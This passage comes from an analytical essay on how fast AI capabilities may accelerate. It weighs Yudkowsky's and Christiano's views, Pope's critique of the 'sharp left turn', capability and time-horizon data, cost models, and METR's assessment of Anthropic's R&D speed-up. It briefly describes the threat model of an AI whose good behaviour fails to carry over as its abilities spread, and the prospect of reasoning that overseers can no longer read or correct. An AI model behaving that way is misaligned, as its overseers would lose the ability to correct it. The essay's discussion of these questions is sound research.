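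Chimpanzees and humans are also about half a step apart. The number of neurons in primates rises in proportion to brain size, so the fourfold difference in size between their brains is six tenths of a tenfold step. The ladder is therefore almost no help in predicting the gap in achievement that the dispute is about.

Elephants are a more obvious problem, since they have about 250 billion neurons. *Neurons And Intelligence* (2019), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, suggests that the number of neurons in the cortex matters more than the total. It gives densities of about 7,000 neurons per milligram of brain tissue for elephants, 25,000 for humans and up to 200,000 for birds, which have small neurons because they need to stay light. The elephant figure can't describe the whole brain, because a 5-kilogram brain at that density would hold only 35 billion neurons. Most of an elephant's neurons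 are in the cerebellum, a densely packed region at the back of the brain that helps control movement.

Counting only neurons in the cortex explains why crows are clever and ranks elephants below humans, but it still ranks the pilot whale first, with nearly twice as many neurons in its neocortex as a person. Anyone who changes the measure whenever an animal seems misplaced is adjusting the ranking to fit what they already believe about animals. Brain size also predicts IQ poorly among humans. Yudkowsky gives a correlation of about 0.3, which accounts for only 9% of the variation.

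Even a perfect ranking of animals would be hard to apply to software. A program that could control a crow's body as well as a crow does might be much better than people at some other task, so "crow-level AI" has no clear meaning.

### Soares's sharp left turn

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, thinks a sudden gain in ability would be especially dangerous. He calls it a "sharp left turn" when an AI system's abilities start to work in many new fields at once but the good behaviour it learned in training doesn't carry over. He reasons that plans based on false beliefs fail in every field, which constantly pushes a system to correct its beliefs, but nothing similar corrects its goals. Humans seem to be an example. Their brains evolved because they helped people leave more offspring, but people have used them to develop physics and to invent contraception, which lets them have fewer children.

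In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope argues that the human leap had a cause that AI development lacks. Animals learn far faster than selection changes their genes, but almost everything they learn is lost when they die. Culture let people pass some of it on, and progress jumped because each generation could then build on what earlier ones had learned.

AI developers don't waste learning on this scale. They put most of their computation into one large training run instead of dividing it among millions of small networks that they then delete. They do train each new model from scratch, but each takes much more computation than the last. If each takes ten times as much, all the earlier models together took only 11% as much as the newest, so reusing their training would save little.

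Pope also denies that contraception shows a trained mind changing its behaviour in new surroundings. Each human brain learns from its own experience, so a modern person and an ancient forager come from different training runs. To repeat what happened in evolution, he says, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose objective left out human values, give it about a billion times as many updates as the outer process, and let it run unsupervised.

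Pope's objection removes the main historical example of a sharp left turn, but it doesn't show that good behaviour will carry over to more capable systems. He compares a list of alignment techniques (methods for making AI systems behave as people intend) with eleven recent advances in capability, and expects no serious conflict between any technique and any advance. However, most of those advances were modest engineering improvements. His prediction is also a judgement rather than an experimental result, and he called for researchers to test such pairs.

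### Checking Pope's numbers

Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, or 630 million seconds. That gives 1.26 billion updates, which agrees with his figure of about 1.2 billion. He then assumes that one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns survives in its culture. That is equivalent to 126,000 updates for each step of natural selection, so he concludes that culture changes about 100,000 times faster than genes.

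The arithmetic is correct, but both inputs are guesses. The conclusion also holds only if a brain update adds as much information as a whole generation of selection. Recall tests suggest that people retain about 0.7 bits per waking second, or about 300 million bits in 20 years. One ten-thousandth of that is about 29,000 bits. Selection adds between 5 and 10,000 bits a generation, so on this measure culture is between 3 and 6,000 times as fast as selection.

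That calculation counts only one person, but the members of a generation learn different things. Counting written text gives a much higher ratio. The 15 trillion tokens of a large training set contain about 6×10¹³ bits, and people wrote them within the last 480 generations. Even if 99.9% of this is repetition, about 125 million bits per generation remain, which is 12,500 times the highest estimate for selection and 25 million times the lowest. Pope is therefore right that culture is faster, but estimates of the ratio vary widely around his figure of 100,000.

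AI does have a similar untapped channel through which progress could suddenly speed up, although Pope claims it has none. Instances lose most of what they work out when their contexts end. At the average pace of the Bun port, Anthropic's 30,000 agents would read and write about 28 trillion tokens in 100 days, nearly twice the 15 trillion of the example training run. If developers could train on all of it, they would have about three times as much material. The benefit could be larger than that, since models may learn more from text produced by agents trying things out than from ordinary text. But it would have to be many orders of magnitude larger to match the gain Pope attributes to human culture.

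One reader of Pope's essay asked whether very long chains of written reasoning now meet his conditions, because the model does so much work between updates. Another replied that training can reward or correct the reasoning itself, while selection can't write an animal's experiences into its genes. The model also keeps what it has learned about human values instead of starting from nothing. But the second reader expected developers to replace readable reasoning with something more efficient, which they could no longer correct this way.

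### The record since 2023

Two series of measurements are long enough to show a jump. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. (It has nothing to do with Cotra's horizon length.)

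The index scores below are from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 page *GPT-6 Astra*. The time horizons are from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), and from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).

| Model | Date | Capabilities Index | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 3.5 minutes |
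| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | – | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | – |

Using data up to December 2025, Epoch found that the best score on the index rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, compared with about 8 before. Adding 13 months of growth at the faster rate to GPT-5's score gives 166, and Astra scored 167.

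Time horizons also began to grow faster. METR's January 2026 table gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with 196 days over the whole series since 2019. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Later estimates of the doubling time are nearer four months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gives 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time.

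METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and in its June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol, it described the figures there as not robust. The series therefore can't show whether progress since March has been steady or sudden.

Steady progress in reliability can look sudden to someone who cares about one particular job. If a job has 100 steps and any error ruins it, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 0.6% of attempts. At 99% it finishes 37%, and at 99.9% it finishes 90%. On the same assumptions, halving the error rate doubles the model's time horizon, which is the length of job it completes half the time. So the time horizon can grow smoothly while a given long job goes from almost impossible to routine within a few doublings.

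### What each view predicted

A leap in AI as sudden as the human one would be easy to notice. The last 1% of nervous-system evolution corresponds to about seven weeks of the 14 years since AlexNet. This comparison of timescales is arbitrary, but neither series shows anything like that leap. Christiano predicted this kind of steady progress and also expected systems to become useful well before they matched people at everything.

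Steady progress so far is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's view, because he expects the jump after AI passes a threshold it may not have reached. Suppose someone gives the two views equal odds and thinks that, if Yudkowsky is right, there was a 20% chance of a jump by now. Seeing none should lower their confidence in his view only from 50% to 44%.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano predicted the date or size of the 2024 acceleration. It came roughly when developers were learning to train models to reason at length, which fits Yudkowsky's emphasis on new methods. But progress followed a steeper trend rather than making a single leap, which is what Christiano would expect. The index can't show how much the change matters in practice, because nobody knows how many points would separate a chimpanzee from a human.

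Yudkowsky did better on one recorded forecast. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that by 2025 an AI system could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025. Because Yudkowsky's probability was about twice Christiano's, someone who had equal confidence in them beforehand should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one on questions of this kind. But the forecast was about how soon AI would reach a certain level, and steady progress that was faster than Christiano expected would produce the same result.

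Economic growth doesn't yet favor Christiano's view over Yudkowsky's. Christiano's test for a gradual transition is whether world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one year. At 3% growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Yudkowsky expects growth to stay close to normal until AI changes everything at once, so ordinary growth also fits his view.

None of these measurements tests the sharp left turn, because they cover only what models can do. Researchers would have to measure both behaviour and ability in the same models, and see whether good behaviour declines when ability spreads to new fields. The clearest evidence of a jump would be a typical year's gain on the index within a few weeks, without a matching increase in computation. A four-year doubling of world output would be strong evidence for Christiano's view.

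## Turning advantages into a forecast of output

A faster mind doesn't finish every job proportionally sooner, because most jobs include steps it can't speed up, such as waiting for an experiment to finish. More copies of a mind increase output only if someone can pay to run them and check their work. A forecast of output therefore has to include the slow steps and the costs.

### Amdahl's law for a whole job

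Amdahl's law, which limits the gain from extra processors, also limits the gain from faster thinking. Suppose a job takes time *T*, and a share *p* of that time goes on steps that become *s* times faster. Those steps now take *pT*/*s*, and the others still take (1 − *p*)*T*. Dividing the old total by the new one gives:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If 70% of a job becomes ten million times faster, the whole job becomes only 3.3 times faster.

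| Share of the job that speeds up | That share 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 10 million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Once the fast steps are a hundred times faster, speeding them up further hardly shortens the job unless they make up nearly all of it. Forecasters should therefore put more effort into estimating *p* than *s*.

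The limit on an algorithm's overall speedup depends on the share of running time taken by the components that can be sped up. The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, writes that if nine-tenths of an algorithm's component processes can be sped up, the algorithm can become at most ten times faster. That is correct only if those components take nine-tenths of the running time. If they take half of it, the algorithm can become at most twice as fast.

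The law describes how long one job takes, but a laboratory can work on other jobs while it waits. With enough instances, it could run a hundred projects at once and finish a hundred times as many, though each would take as long as before. Whatever the projects share then limits total output. If one person must check every result, at ten minutes each, they can approve at most 240 in a 40-hour week, however many instances produce them.

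### What the slow share consists of

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which 70 go on reading, thinking and programming, 20 on running experiments and 10 on waiting for people to approve things. If the first part becomes almost instant, the project takes about 30 days. If AI then designs experiments that need half as much computer time, it takes 20 days, and if approval also takes half as long, it takes 15. Shortening the experiments and approval therefore raises the speed-up from 3.3 times to 6.7 times.

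*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists five possible bottlenecks in AI research: human labour, data, and computing power for three uses, namely experiments, training and running the AI researchers. It cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and 10% on final training runs. A researcher who thinks faster but needs the same experiments still has to wait for the computing power to run them.

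AI can shorten this wait by choosing better experiments or making the programs more efficient. But some efficiency gains run out quickly. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed by using the rest. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of the process it is good at, then progress slows because the other parts haven't improved.

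The supply of chips and electricity is harder to speed up. An AI system might design a chip in a day, but building a factory still takes years, and each batch of chips takes months to make. Politics can add further delay. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Human review is partly a choice. An organisation can let models check most of the work, as Anthropic does with its agents, but it then has to accept the mistakes they miss. Automatic tests are a poor substitute for a careful reader. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 study in which AI agents wrote code changes that passed a benchmark's tests, but the programs' maintainers would have rejected about half of them.

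### What a finished task costs

A fair price for AI work includes the failed attempts and the checking. Let *a* be the cost of one attempt, *r* the cost of checking it, *q* the chance that it succeeds and *h* the cost of having a person do the task. If a person takes over whenever the AI fails, the expected cost is:

*a* + *r* + (1 − *q*)*h*

Using the AI first saves money only if *a* + *r* is less than *qh*.

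OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for this calculation. In October 2026 the company estimated that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Suppose such a task takes a person three hours at $100 an hour, an attempt by the agent costs $20, checking it takes half an hour, and the person does the task if the agent fails. The expected cost is 20 + 50 + 0.54 × 300 = $232, compared with $300 for the person alone. If checking takes an hour and a half, the expected cost rises to $332, and using the agent costs more than having the person do the task alone.

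The saving also depends on the kind of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve its models. At a 25% success rate, the first sum comes to $295, so the AI saves almost nothing. The sum also assumes, in the AI's favour, that the checker catches every failure and that the failed tasks are no harder than average for the person who takes over.

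Repeating attempts until one worked would be cheaper, at (*a* + *r*) ÷ *q*, or $152, but only if attempts succeeded independently. Copies of a model tend to fail at the same tasks, so some tasks would never be completed this way.

At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. An employee who costs $500,000 a year costs about $2,000 per working day, which is less than the median researcher's AI use at list prices. OpenAI's own costs for that use may be well below list prices. When a survey posed a hypothetical trade, the median answer was that researchers would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the tools for three months.

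The translation of Bun shows that AI can save much more time than money. It was about 33 times faster than Sumner's estimate for three engineers. But if each engineer would have cost $200,000, the translation was less than four times cheaper, because it used $165,000 of tokens.

People disagree about whether the price per task is still falling, partly because they mean different tasks. The price of a fixed task tends to fall as cheaper models become able to do it, but the hardest task a model can manage may get more expensive, because harder work takes more tokens and often more agents. Suppose the price per token falls by two-thirds while an attempt comes to need five times as many tokens. Each attempt then costs 67% more, but if the success rate also doubles from 23% to 46%, each success costs 17% less.

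Spending figures don't settle the dispute. The median OpenAI researcher's usage rose 62% between September and October, but that could reflect more tasks, harder tasks or more attempts at each. METR has a more direct measure, which The Decoder describes as a way to find the point at which agents become more expensive than people. It covers only agents working alone, but usually a person decides when to use them.

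### The speed explosion

In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff argued that fast machines could speed up their own development. Chalmers later called this a speed explosion. Suppose engineers double the speed of computers every two years, and machines with human-level ability then take over the design work. After two years the machines run twice as fast, so they need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three:

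2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The total never exceeds four years, so on these assumptions speed would become infinite by then. Growth that reaches infinity at a definite date is called hyperbolic. Exponential growth is much slower because every doubling takes the same amount of time. If speed doubles every two years, it grows a thousandfold in 20 years. In a hyperbolic model of Bostrom's that Thorstad cites, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

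Thorstad thinks a claim this strong needs equally strong evidence, because rapid growth often levels off. In 1960 researchers fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population and predicted that it would become infinite in 2026. The United Nations projection he cites shows the population levelling off at about 11 billion.

Thorstad's main objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept up its pace only by hiring far more people and spending far more money. Thorstad adds that AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because it lies in the problem itself.

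His semiconductor figure is a weaker objection to the speed explosion than it seems. At one doubling every two years, those 43 years contain about 21 doublings, so each took roughly 14% more research than the last. Designers who think twice as fast after every doubling would more than make up for that increase. A fixed delay in each round would slow them down much more than the extra research does.

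| Assumption | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|
| Designers never get faster | 20 years |
| Designers speed up with their computers | 4.0 years |
| The same, but each doubling takes 14% more research | 4.7 years |
| The same, but 30% of the first two-year round never speeds up | 8.8 years |
| Both difficulties, with the slow part also growing by 14% each time | 15.1 years |

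If 30% of each two-year round is fixed, a round takes at least 0.6 years. Growth then becomes exponential instead of hyperbolic, so it never reaches infinity. It would still be more than three times as fast as doubling every two years.

Physical limits also rule out infinite speed. Thorstad reports that many forecasters expected Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity every two years, to end in the 2020s, and that most of the others thought it had already ended. Growth could still surge before machines reach a limit, but the limit caps the total gain. The assumption that machines will keep thinking faster is also doubtful. Processor clock speeds have risen little since the mid-2000s, and newer chips improve mostly by doing more things at once.

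Thorstad argues against the prospect of machines that surpass people by as much as people surpass mice. He concedes that falling research productivity may not seriously threaten progress that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. His objections are therefore of little use for forecasting the next five years, which requires knowing about those smaller steps.

### How much more programmers produce

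Programming is the best-measured case of people working with AI. He and colleagues (July 2026) studied 802 developers and found 2.09 times as many pull requests (proposed changes to a program). Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found up to 180% more coding activity but only 30% more releases of finished software.

Amdahl's law can roughly explain that gap. If coding became 2.8 times faster and releases came 1.3 times as often, coding would have taken up about 36% of the work behind a release. The rest would be work such as deciding what to build, testing and fixing. This is only an illustration, because more coding activity can also mean smaller or less useful changes.

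Anthropic's figures raise the same difficulty. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and not their quality. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that, under standard economic assumptions, the increase still implies that coding agents alone more than double what a researcher gets done.

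Trials that assign tasks at random ought to give better evidence, but they have become hard to run. METR's 2025 trial found that AI slowed experienced open-source developers down. In a newer trial, which METR discussed in February 2026, developers held back some tasks because they might have had to do them without AI. Those were probably the tasks where AI helps most, so the trial would underestimate AI's effect.

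Surveys probably err in the other direction. Technical workers in a METR survey estimated their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times, and Anthropic staff using Claude Mythos Preview estimated theirs at about 4 times. METR reviewed one such staff survey in May 2026. It criticised the small sample and the framing, and noted earlier research showing that people answer such questions inaccurately.

### Whether the feedback sustains itself

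AI companies can use better AI to do better AI research. Cunningham, whose September 2026 paper lists the bottlenecks, is an economist at METR. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this feedback would make progress keep accelerating, even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × extra research effort per point of capability × points of capability per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

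The return to research is how fast algorithms improve divided by how fast research effort grows. Algorithms have improved roughly threefold each year and research effort has grown at about the same rate, so the return is set at 1. Capability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where one unit of algorithmic progress, an improvement of about 2.7 times, adds about 6.5 points. The condition therefore holds if each extra point raises research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

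Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. If AI went from giving researchers no help to making them four times as productive over those 16 points, each point raised their productivity by about 9%, because 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. That is below the threshold, and they think fourfold is very likely too high. They conclude that the feedback isn't yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger.

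The threshold is less certain than the comparison suggests. In one estimate they cite, algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. This would double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7%, so the 9% would be enough. But if AI had only doubled productivity, each point would have added just over 4%, which is below both thresholds. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assumed. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. If effort is growing faster, the same progress in algorithms would imply a lower return to research and a higher threshold.

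Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be narrow. Models could improve rapidly at tasks that a program can check, such as making an algorithm faster, but more slowly at the rest of the economy's work. Some new algorithms also help only in very large training runs, so their benefits would be delayed until more chips were available. Cunningham and colleagues think progress in one area could still spread to others. For example, a narrow system might discover a way for models to keep learning during use.

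### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, as measured by its automation index. The company used its own models to make the ratings behind the index. It found no sustained doubling of its research pace.

METR, an outside group, has since come to a different view. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on more than 11 weeks of access to internal data and about 15 staff interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

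The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable analyses give figures between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. This figure might be lower because earlier scores understated Anthropic's models, or because other companies tune theirs more closely to benchmarks.

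METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI caused about 80% of the present speed-up, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It also warns that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

This would be a large change in Cunningham and colleagues' model. If training computation grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold, the model predicts a rise of about 17 index points a year, close to the 15 that Epoch measured. For scores to rise 1.9 times as fast with the same growth in computation, algorithms would have to improve about 31-fold a year. For scores to rise 1.3 times as fast, they would have to improve between six- and sevenfold. Either Anthropic's methods are advancing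 extraordinarily quickly, or part of the rise comes from training aimed at the kinds of task the index measures.

Employees gave even higher estimates in informal polls, saying the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. METR treats this as very weak evidence. The estimate is at least compatible with an overall doubling, since doing 55% of the work 12 times as fast would halve the total time.

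The public can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap, but accepted that withholding them makes METR's work harder to verify. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report with the company's own analysis. METR's staff didn't fully agree among themselves, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

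Whether the pace has doubled matters partly because Anthropic used that figure. It wrote in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, and that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

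Some readers drew stronger conclusions. Zvi Mowshowitz collects several in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold its own policy sets for "dramatic acceleration". Benjamin Todd extrapolates the company's automation data to nearly full automation by the end of 2027. Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck.

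A doubled pace isn't enough to support those dates. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a doubling of research effort eventually yields one extra doubling of algorithmic efficiency, because later improvements are harder to find. That is worth about 4.5 index points, or less than four months of progress at the earlier rate. AI's contribution has to keep growing to hold progress at twice the old pace, and has to grow faster still to speed it up further. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in that finding, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.
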